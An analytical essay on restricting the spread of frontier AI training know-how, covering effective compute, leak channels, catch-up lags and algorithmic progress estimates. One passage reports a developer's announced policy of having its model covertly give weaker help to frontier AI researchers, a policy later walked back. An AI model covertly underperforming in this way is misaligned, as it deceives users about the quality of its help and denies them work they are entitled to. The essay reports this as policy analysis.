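# Restricting the spread of frontier AI training know-how: whether, how and when

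## What is frontier training know-how, and what would it mean to restrict its spread?

Frontier training know-how is the methods and practical skill that let a developer train a more capable artificial intelligence (AI) model from the same computing power and data. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models at any given time, and people in the field call both the models and the companies "the frontier". Each company has worked out recipes its rivals lack for cleaning text, arranging a network, rewarding a model for solving a problem and keeping a huge computing cluster running efficiently. Some of these recipes are in published papers, and many are trade secrets. Researchers, companies and officials disagree about whether to slow the spread of the secret ones, leave it alone or speed it up.

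### How developers make a frontier model

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how a model is made. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to "pretrain" a model on a very large dataset, and then draws out the model's latent abilities by prompting it or training it further.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. The usual score is the pretraining loss, the average surprise over a stretch of text that the model has not trained on:

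L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same number. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to settle open problems in mathematics about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct next token rose from roughly 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

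A developer's methods affect almost every part of this process. A mixture-of-experts design sends each token through only part of the network, which saves computation. Developers use scaling laws to decide how to split a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. Better filtering removes junk from the data, and lower-precision arithmetic lets each chip do more computation in the same time. As a result, two developers with the same chips and raw text can end up with quite different losses.

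Next comes post-training, which at the frontier now involves a lot of reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, inside a software environment that scores the result, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People have to design these environments and their scoring. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

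The best public evidence for how much this stage adds is Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of a general capability index. The figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his post.

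| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. Nearly all of the 22-point gain therefore came after pretraining. The table doesn't show how much of it came from better methods and how much from using more computing power for RL, so we can't credit the gain to know-how alone.

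Pretraining still matters, though. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi interprets OpenAI's data as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining has improved again since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

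Finally, know-how includes inference, which means running the finished model. Engineers can store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs more cheaply, or let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers ("chain of thought"). OpenAI points out that chain of thought drastically raises capability without changing the pretraining loss. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview reported in Exame's *Como cada nova versão do Claude se torna mais barata?* (2026) that a model that runs more efficiently is also cheaper to train, because RL is in practice inference in a controlled environment with a reward attached.

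### What counts as an insight, and what makes it leak

The most careful definition available is from the research organisation RAND. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems materially more efficient, more capable, easier to deploy or better in some similar way. They sort them into three categories:

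- pretraining and training-time insights, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models;
- post-training insights, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers;
- inference and deployment insights, such as speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes chips, trained models and raw datasets, though a method for cleaning data counts as an insight. It also excludes textbook knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary system. The categories overlap (chain of thought appears in two of them), which matters little for analysis but might matter a lot to someone drafting a rule.

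RAND also lists six properties of insights. The first four in this table affect how easily an insight leaks, and the last two affect how valuable it is to whoever gets it.

| Property | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it contain? | One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode. A pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is harder to carry off. |
| Access | How many people need it to do their jobs? | Every additional engineer or contractor is another possible leak. |
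| Medium | Is it in code, documents, slides, weights or somebody's head? | The answer determines which kinds of theft or carelessness can expose it. |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Anyone could see that reasoning models existed. A subtle training trick may leave no trace. |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, chips and tasks? | General methods are more attractive targets than niche ones. |
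| Shelf life | How soon will it be obsolete, or a rival find it independently? | Some insights give an advantage for weeks, others perhaps for years. |

Bulky secrets are harder to steal, but the most valuable ones are not reliably bulky. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

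Outsiders can also observe more than companies would like. In *Reiner Pope*, Dwarkesh recorded a blackboard lecture by the head of a chip startup, who worked out a surprising amount about the leading companies' methods from a few equations and the prices they charge customers. Outsiders can estimate a system's general features this way, such as the memory it needs to handle long texts, but they are much less likely to work out how somebody designed a reward.

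### Holding one model and being able to build the next

Know-how is different from other things that people steal, sell or put under export controls, such as model weights. Someone who obtains a frontier model's weights can run the model at once, adapt it and profit from it without further research. An insight gives them nothing to run, but they can apply it to their next model and the ones after that, on their own machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and argue that it makes some insights more valuable than any single model. For example, a rival that learned the core of RLHF before its inventors published it would have gained no product, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

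A training recipe gives little advantage to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although such a group could sell it to someone better equipped. Model weights are easier to use, because running a model takes far fewer resources than training one.

The separation isn't perfect, because a model's weights reveal some of the methods that produced it. This is true even of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, when the developer has kept the training method private.

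Access to a finished model reveals less of the know-how. A customer who pays to use one over the internet gets its answers, but not its weights or training recipe. The customer can still save those answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Developers ordinarily use it to train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", because the student is cheaper to run. A competitor can do the same with somebody else's teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities, but the competitor doesn't get the environments, rewards and data filters that produced them, so it will need a new teacher when the frontier moves. People use the word "distillation" loosely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead uses "drafting", a term from cycling, for all the ways of saving effort by following a leader, and treats distillation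 as only one of them.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some know-how is recorded in code and documents, which a thief can copy and an employer can secure. The rest is tacit, meaning skill that written instructions don't fully convey. An engineer who has managed several large training runs may sense that a fluctuation in the loss curve is harmless without being able to write down a rule for telling. The same recipe usually exists in both forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documents and as its developers' knowledge, so an adversary could get it by hacking, by stealing papers or by getting someone to talk.

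A ban on publishing papers would not stop tacit skill from spreading when researchers change jobs. On the other hand, a stolen document may be of little use to a thief who lacks the people to make it work. How much protection that gives depends on how much of the know-how is tacit, and that share may be shrinking. In November 2026 Anthropic made a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) transcribed in part. In it, co-founder Tom Brown recalls that moving Claude, the company's AI model, to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. He says that with the newest type, the company's Mythos model did the job in three days with almost no human help. Brown was pitching to investors, so his account warrants some skepticism. If it is even roughly right, though, someone with access to such a model can now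 do work that used to require dozens of skilled engineers.

### Effective compute

Brown's presentation also contains the clearest explanation of how know-how and chips fit together. Companies think in terms of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods:

effective compute = physical compute × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ …

Each m is a "compute multiplier". If training a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute, a 4x multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25. Or it can use all 100 and get a model that would previously have needed 400.

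Brown adds that multipliers stack. If so, a 4x and a 2x together make 8x, and the original model now takes 12.5 units to train. The combined gain will be less than 8x if the two methods fix the same inefficiency.

The same arithmetic gives the value of a leak. If a follower with 100 units of compute learns a method that makes training four times as efficient, it can train as if it had 400 units. Without the method, it would need enough chips to supply the other 300, which is why arguments about secrets quickly become arguments about hardware. These gains also accumulate quickly. RAND cites a roughly threefold gain each year from better algorithms.

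### From active sharing to legal prohibition

"Restricting the spread" can mean many things, and so can the alternatives. In the most open approach, a developer or government would actively spread know-how by teaching it, releasing working code or helping others catch up. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, wants something like this, with AI self-improvement opened up and democratised as far as possible.

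Free publication is more passive, in that researchers publish what they like and nobody stops them. The transformer and RLHF became public this way. Publication can also be partial. Pachocki released OpenAI's loss figures, which show how well its methods work, without releasing the methods themselves. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, and judged shared safety measures to be worth that disadvantage.

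Frontier companies normally stay silent by choice. They usually treat even figures like Pachocki's as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. An unusual example appears in Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026), which reports on a slide said to come from an Anthropic investor presentation, though nobody has independently confirmed its origin. The slide shows the company's pretraining multiplier climbing from July 2024 to October 2026, but the axis has no numbers and, according to a footnote, the placement of the points is illustrative. One academic dismissed the chart as empty, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote ordinary legal language and took the curve seriously. Jacob Coxon, who describes himself as a former researcher at the company,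 said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality agreement.

A company that keeps its know-how secret can guard it loosely or strictly, and RAND sets out five levels of security for companies that want to protect it. A company can also obstruct others' work. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its Fable 5 model would covertly give less effective help to people doing frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious, and Willison reports that the company walked the policy back.

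The strictest option is legal prohibition, where a government forbids people to publish certain methods or pass them to certain recipients. Even that would probably only delay their spread. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) starts from the observation that reproducing a capability tends to get cheaper once somebody has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. A ban on sharing methods wouldn't stop hardware from getting cheaper or rivals from having the same ideas independently.

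A government can choose different points on this range for different methods. Many post-training and inference methods are cheap enough for a small team to apply to an open-weight model, so a government worried about individuals building weapons would scrutinize those most. A government worried about a rival state training frontier models would care more about pretraining recipes, which are useless to anyone without a large cluster. Some methods can't be sorted by purpose. RLHF made models more useful and better aligned with what people wanted, and keeping it secret would have held back both.

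A restriction can also treat recipients differently. Kaplan wants outside auditors working inside AI companies, and they might be allowed to see methods that competitors may not. Howard suggested a stranger arrangement for people who want to slow AI development, in which the company with the best model would have to stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access to it.

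## How does training know-how spread, and how long does a lead last?

A rival can pick up a lot of frontier know-how without stealing anything. It can read papers, study models whose weights are public, hire or talk to people who have the know-how, or see that a product works and try to build the same thing. These practices are all lawful or at least routine, although an engineer who tells a friend about a training trick may well be breaking an employment contract.

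### Papers, weights and people

Developers still spread important methods by publishing them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published MLA, which shrinks the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that grades each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem. With GRPO, the developer doesn't need to train a second network to estimate how good an average attempt would be. Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), another Chinese developer, adopted DeepSeek's "sparse attention", in which the model looks back at only some of the earlier text. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai modified the method for GLM-5.2 to cut processing further, which made longer inputs practical.

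Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes many Chinese labs building on their peers' innovations in this way and thinks it lets breakthroughs spread much faster in China. American companies can read the same papers, though. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the big companies still follow the academic literature, so a published method helps leaders as well as followers.

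Open weights reveal less than a paper does. They show the network's design, but developers can release them without explaining how they trained the model. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2's weights under a permissive licence without disclosing the model's training data or the methods specific to it. Open weights also spread know-how indirectly, because outsiders experiment on them. When Meta's Llama was the best open model, researchers in the US and China used it for their research, and Lambert says the results shaped later models. Alibaba's Qwen now fills that role.

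How much know-how spreads through open models depends on a few companies, and they change their minds. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with an open one. Meta argued publicly for open models, then planned a closed one, and then apparently decided to open versions of it "eventually".

Followers can also buy parts of a leader's training set-up if they wait. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, but ChinaTalk reports that the sellers often offer them to more customers some months later, at much lower prices.

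The evidence on whether researchers take know-how with them when they change employer is mostly indirect. The French startup Mistral is a suggestive case. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, mention a "Mistral exodus" from Meta's research lab around mid-2023. By December 2023 Mistral had released Mixtral-8x7B, which they credit with building momentum among open models toward GPT-4's level. This fits the idea that people carry tacit skill with them, but we don't know how Mistral would have done with other staff.

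Higher pay also draws staff toward the frontier. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is roughly double even after adjusting for living costs. Ho guesses that this is partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. But 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. These researchers add to China's talent, but those who have never worked at an American lab can't bring its secrets with them.

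Informal talk is even harder to measure. Lambert says it is accepted in Silicon Valley that people discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends after work, as a sort of exchange of favours. If he is right, such talk mainly helps companies whose staff have friends at the leading labs and something to offer in return, so it probably helps an American competitor more than a lab in Beijing.

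### Copying what somebody has shown to be possible

A developer can also work backwards from a product. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know it can be done and put a lot of effort into doing it too, because they no longer risk spending a year on something impossible.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the clearest example. DeepMind presented its results at a scientific competition at the end of November 2020, in a talk that outlined the approach, but released no full paper or code. David Baker's group at the University of Washington tried network designs based on related ideas and released its own system, RoseTTAFold, in mid-June 2021, a month before DeepMind published its full method and code. So in under seven months, a small academic team working from an outline and the knowledge that the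 problem was solvable had approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy, though not equalled it. But AlphaFold 2 was small enough for a university group to attempt, which isn't true of a frontier language model.

Reasoning models, which rely on a long chain of thought, are a more relevant example. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It hid the raw chains of thought and did not publish the training recipe.

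Cloutier and colleagues list several earlier hints available to competitors. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of a solution and had hired the reasoning researcher Noam Brown, and by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more computation at answer time. Rival models followed quickly. The table uses release dates and compute estimates from Epoch AI, with compute measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

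| Model | Developer | Released | Months after o1-preview | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 5 March 2025 | 5.7 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (speculative) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 6.4 | unknown |

Epoch AI gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, ten times R1's figure. This assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training. Ho also warns that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

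Whether R1 "matched" o1 depends on the test. On a set of reasoning benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues ran, R1's January version was 12.1 points behind o1, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025. By that standard, OpenAI's lead lasted 8.5 months, about twice as long as the release dates suggest. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a paper on its reinforcement learning method, so later followers could study a method that worked.

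Training time also limits how fast anyone can copy. Ho points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need to run the training, which he estimates would take about three months, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

### Measuring the lag

Most estimates of how far followers trail rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical model, as the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, gives each AI model a single capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. In its usual form the expected score is:

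expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer program finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared without having taken exactly the same tests.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months, or about 7 points.

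The four-month estimate favours the followers, because it counts the open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in just 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When the researchers required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. A rough cross-check also supports the longer figure. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

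Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14. The high came from GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Open models trailed the frontier by only three months over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that the Chinese-American comparison used a stricter test, treating two models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other. Another is that for much of the period the best open models were Meta's, which are American.

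Both comparisons probably understate the gap. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and the index includes only models with enough public test results. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Across 17 benchmarks, open models also trail by roughly eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on, compared with four to six months on public ones. Part of the difference may arise because people often run private tests through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve open models with subtle faults.

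Averages also hide a lot of variation, and Lambert has argued against averaging across tests at all. He expects open models to stay close to closed ones in coding, where there is plenty of public data and a program can check the answers. The measured gap for GLM-5.2, an open model, depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on a popular index from the company Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it four to seven months behind in hacking. It performed like a February model on narrow tasks and like one from the previous November on longer attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

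### Looking back and looking forward

All these figures look backward, measuring how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. Somebody deciding whether to protect a new method wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, which is a forward-looking lag. If L(t) is the leader's score at time t and F(t) the follower's, then the backward lag b and the forward lag f satisfy:

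L(t − b) = F(t)  and  F(t + f) = L(t)

If both scores rise in straight lines, the backward lag b is the gap in points divided by the leader's speed, and the forward lag f is the same gap divided by the follower's speed. With a gap of 8 points and a leader gaining 14 a year, the backward lag is about seven months, whatever the follower's speed. The forward lag is also seven months if the follower matches the leader's speed, but nearly ten if it gains only 10 points a year. Nobody can observe today's forward lag, so any figure for it is a forecast.

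In July 2026 scaling01 made both kinds of estimate for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese startup Moonshot had just announced. The forward estimates concern Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April.

| Measure | Method | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, Artificial Analysis index | Nearest US models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Backward, Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines | 2.9 |
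| Backward, ECI | Nearest US models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Backward, ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward from Mythos Preview, ECI | Moonshot's and Z.ai's own trends | 8.6 and 8.8 |
| Forward from Mythos Preview, ECI | Trend for all Chinese models | 11 |

So the same model was between one and six months behind, and the next target would perhaps be matched nine to eleven months after its release. scaling01 trusts the ECI figures more, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The forward estimates are less certain, since the Mythos score was converted from Anthropic's in-house scale and the trends may not hold.

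We can check these estimates against older models that have since been passed. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has 147.3 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it with 148.2 in late January 2026, about nine months later. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.0 points, and Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 in April 2026, a little over eight months later. Each margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but both cases fit a forward lag of eight or nine months much better than one of four.

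At a summit at Tsinghua University, Chinese AI developers put their chances of overtaking the leader within three to five years at under 20%, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. They saw a shortage of computing power as their main handicap.

### Are leads getting shorter?

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim that open models catch up in half the time with each new era. They divide recent history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use benchmarks typical of each era to measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after that model's release. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to catch o1. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in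 six months.

The trend is based on three data points, and the authors chose the starting models and benchmarks. Six months is about 70% of 8.5 months, so "half" is accurate only if the agent era begins with Opus 4.5, which scored below GPT-5.2 on the authors' own tests. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the era from its release.

Leading companies have also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues report that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days to 120 and then to 51. Dividing each catch-up time by the release interval of its era gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 to 3.6 releases. By that count followers aren't gaining on the frontier, because although they match the first model of an era sooner, the leaders have released at least as many newer ones by then.

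Other evidence suggests that the gap is steady or growing. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that it was holding at about six months and would most likely be six to nine months in the future. On both private and public benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, but it narrowed on AISI's hacking tests.

Extending a trend line can give a wrong forecast. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted one to the lags on a single Artificial Analysis measure and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December 2026, though it warned that one benchmark didn't give the whole picture. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring Chinese model, scored 47. Artificial Analysis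 had changed its method in the meantime. This slightly disadvantaged the Chinese models, but not by nearly enough to explain the 18-point gap.

### The picture in late 2026

The newest estimates of the lead are about six or seven months. Epoch AI's running list *Open-weight models* includes an October finding that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking ability. A September test of models' reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture showed a gap of about seven months.

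Some press reports in the same weeks gave a very different impression. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, put the performance gap at a record low of around 3%. That percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores on the scale rise. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) carried a Bloomberg Businessweek report that Kimi K3 had practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Businessweek had seven models build an online coffee shop. Most got full marks for function, and Kimi K3 cost $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. The test is useful for comparing what the models cost for this kind of task, but it can't show which is more capable, because most of them completed it.

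Qian thinks people commonly confuse frontier capability with other things, such as real-world impact. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she writes that this is partly why they keep describing China as catching up, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind.

The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in November that it could reach nine months. The US government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is a projection, though, while ECI estimates of the past lag, made in 2026, ranged from about four to six months.

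### Why a follower catches up

If the lag grows to nine months, it will be hard to tell why. Within the same few months, Chinese developers lost access to chips and to American models' outputs, and the leaders released stronger models. A lag combines the effects of know-how, compute, distillation and the follower's own discoveries.

A model's gains can be hard to trace even when its base model hasn't changed. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. That rules out a better pretraining recipe, but the gain could have come from published methods, Z.ai's own ideas, another model's answers or more computing power for reinforcement learning. The origin of the reasoning models of early 2025 is also unclear. Google and Anthropic may have copied o1, or they may already have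 been building something similar, since every major lab was publishing on the subject before o1 came out.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes, has tried to separate the causes of the American lead over China. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, and the institute calculates from past trends that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5 months, which is close to the observed lag.

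The estimates add up to the lag almost too neatly. If compute and distillation explain all of it, then papers, staff moves, gossip and reconstruction gave Chinese labs no net advantage. That is possible if know-how flows equally in both directions. But the distillation figure rests on little evidence, and an error of a few months could hide a substantial effect from the other channels. ChinaTalk's author suspects that following the leader is worth more than 6.5 months in total.

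Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They would need far fewer experiments if they could simply adopt finished training recipes from frontier developers. This suggests that, whatever they learn through lawful channels, they still have to find out for themselves what works on their own models and chips.

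## How much does know-how matter beside computing power?

Researchers measure know-how by the compute it saves. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how little compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet, the best program of 2012 for recognising objects in photographs. By 2019, researchers could train a network to AlexNet's level with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, the usual trend in chip-making would have improved hardware 11-fold.

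### Estimates for language models

The standard historical estimate for language models is a gain of about 3x a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss L from its number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To account for better methods, the researchers let an "effective" N and D grow exponentially with the date, so that a newer model behaves like an older one with more weights and more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates combine into a single growth rate for effective compute.

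"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly efficiency gain of 1.8x to 5x. Growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which is now an important part of training.

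Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scoring method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures finished models and so includes post-training. They wrote a model's capability C in terms of its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models that shared a recipe but differed in compute, and there was enough data for only three families, all generations of Meta's Llama. With an average k of 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

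The 6x estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives 4x, Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. I'd treat 6x as weak evidence that progress has been faster than 3x when post-training is included. Neither estimate covers 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster.

### Matching an old model gets cheaper faster

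A leading company wants to know how much better its next model will be for the same compute, while a follower may only want to know how little compute it needs to match last year's model. Progress by the second measure is much faster. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

We can estimate a general rate of catch-up by fixing a score on the Artificial Analysis index and tracking the least compute anyone has used to reach it. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, that compute fell by a median of 16x a year across score levels. A weighted average that favours the levels with more data gives nearly 60x. Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation in 2025 and got a median of about 10x, with a range from 2x to 400x, but they considered the method quite unreliable.

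We have good reasons to doubt the high figures. The yearly fall is 2x at one score level and almost 30,000x at another, partly because some developers make up for poor methods with a lot of compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less compute about a week later, which is too soon for better methods to explain the difference. The data also leave out many closed models, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used. But Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model don't explain the result, since removing them only lowers the weighted average from 57x to 44x and leaves the median at 16x.

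A bigger problem is that the rate includes more than improvements in frontier methods. Developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to running. Followers can also save compute by distilling a stronger model, which doesn't help the company that made it. So followers have probably been catching up much faster than 3x a year, but frontier methods haven't necessarily improved that fast.

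### Methods that need a large computer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that a compute multiplier is often not the same for everyone, which makes it harder to use. They set out to explain the 22,000x total gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 estimate.

The researchers first trained small transformers with individual improvements removed. Most of the improvements had multipliers below 2x. Together, the changes they tested gave 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7x, so multipliers compound less than Brown told Anthropic's investors. Even after adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, they could account for less than 100x at small scale.

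They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older network design, at several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a gain of 352x. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between model size and training text, multiplies the gain by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360x gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

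This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models tested had fewer than 30 million weights. It also stops at 2023, and some of the original 22,000x remains unexplained. Still, the growing advantage of transformers was measured, and it means developers with more compute have gained more from the same published idea.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives two simple formulas that show why this matters for secrets. Let C be capability, A the quality of a developer's methods and T its training compute. The usual assumption is C = A × T. If methods work only when there is enough compute to use them, an extreme version is:

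C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a follower has A = 10 and T = 10, and a leader with much more compute has A = 100. The follower starts at 100 under either formula. If it learns all the leader's methods, it rises to 1,000 under the usual assumption but stays at 100 under the extreme one. Real methods fall in between. The closer they are to the extreme, the less a company gains by hiding them from rivals with small clusters, although a rival with a large cluster would still benefit from them.

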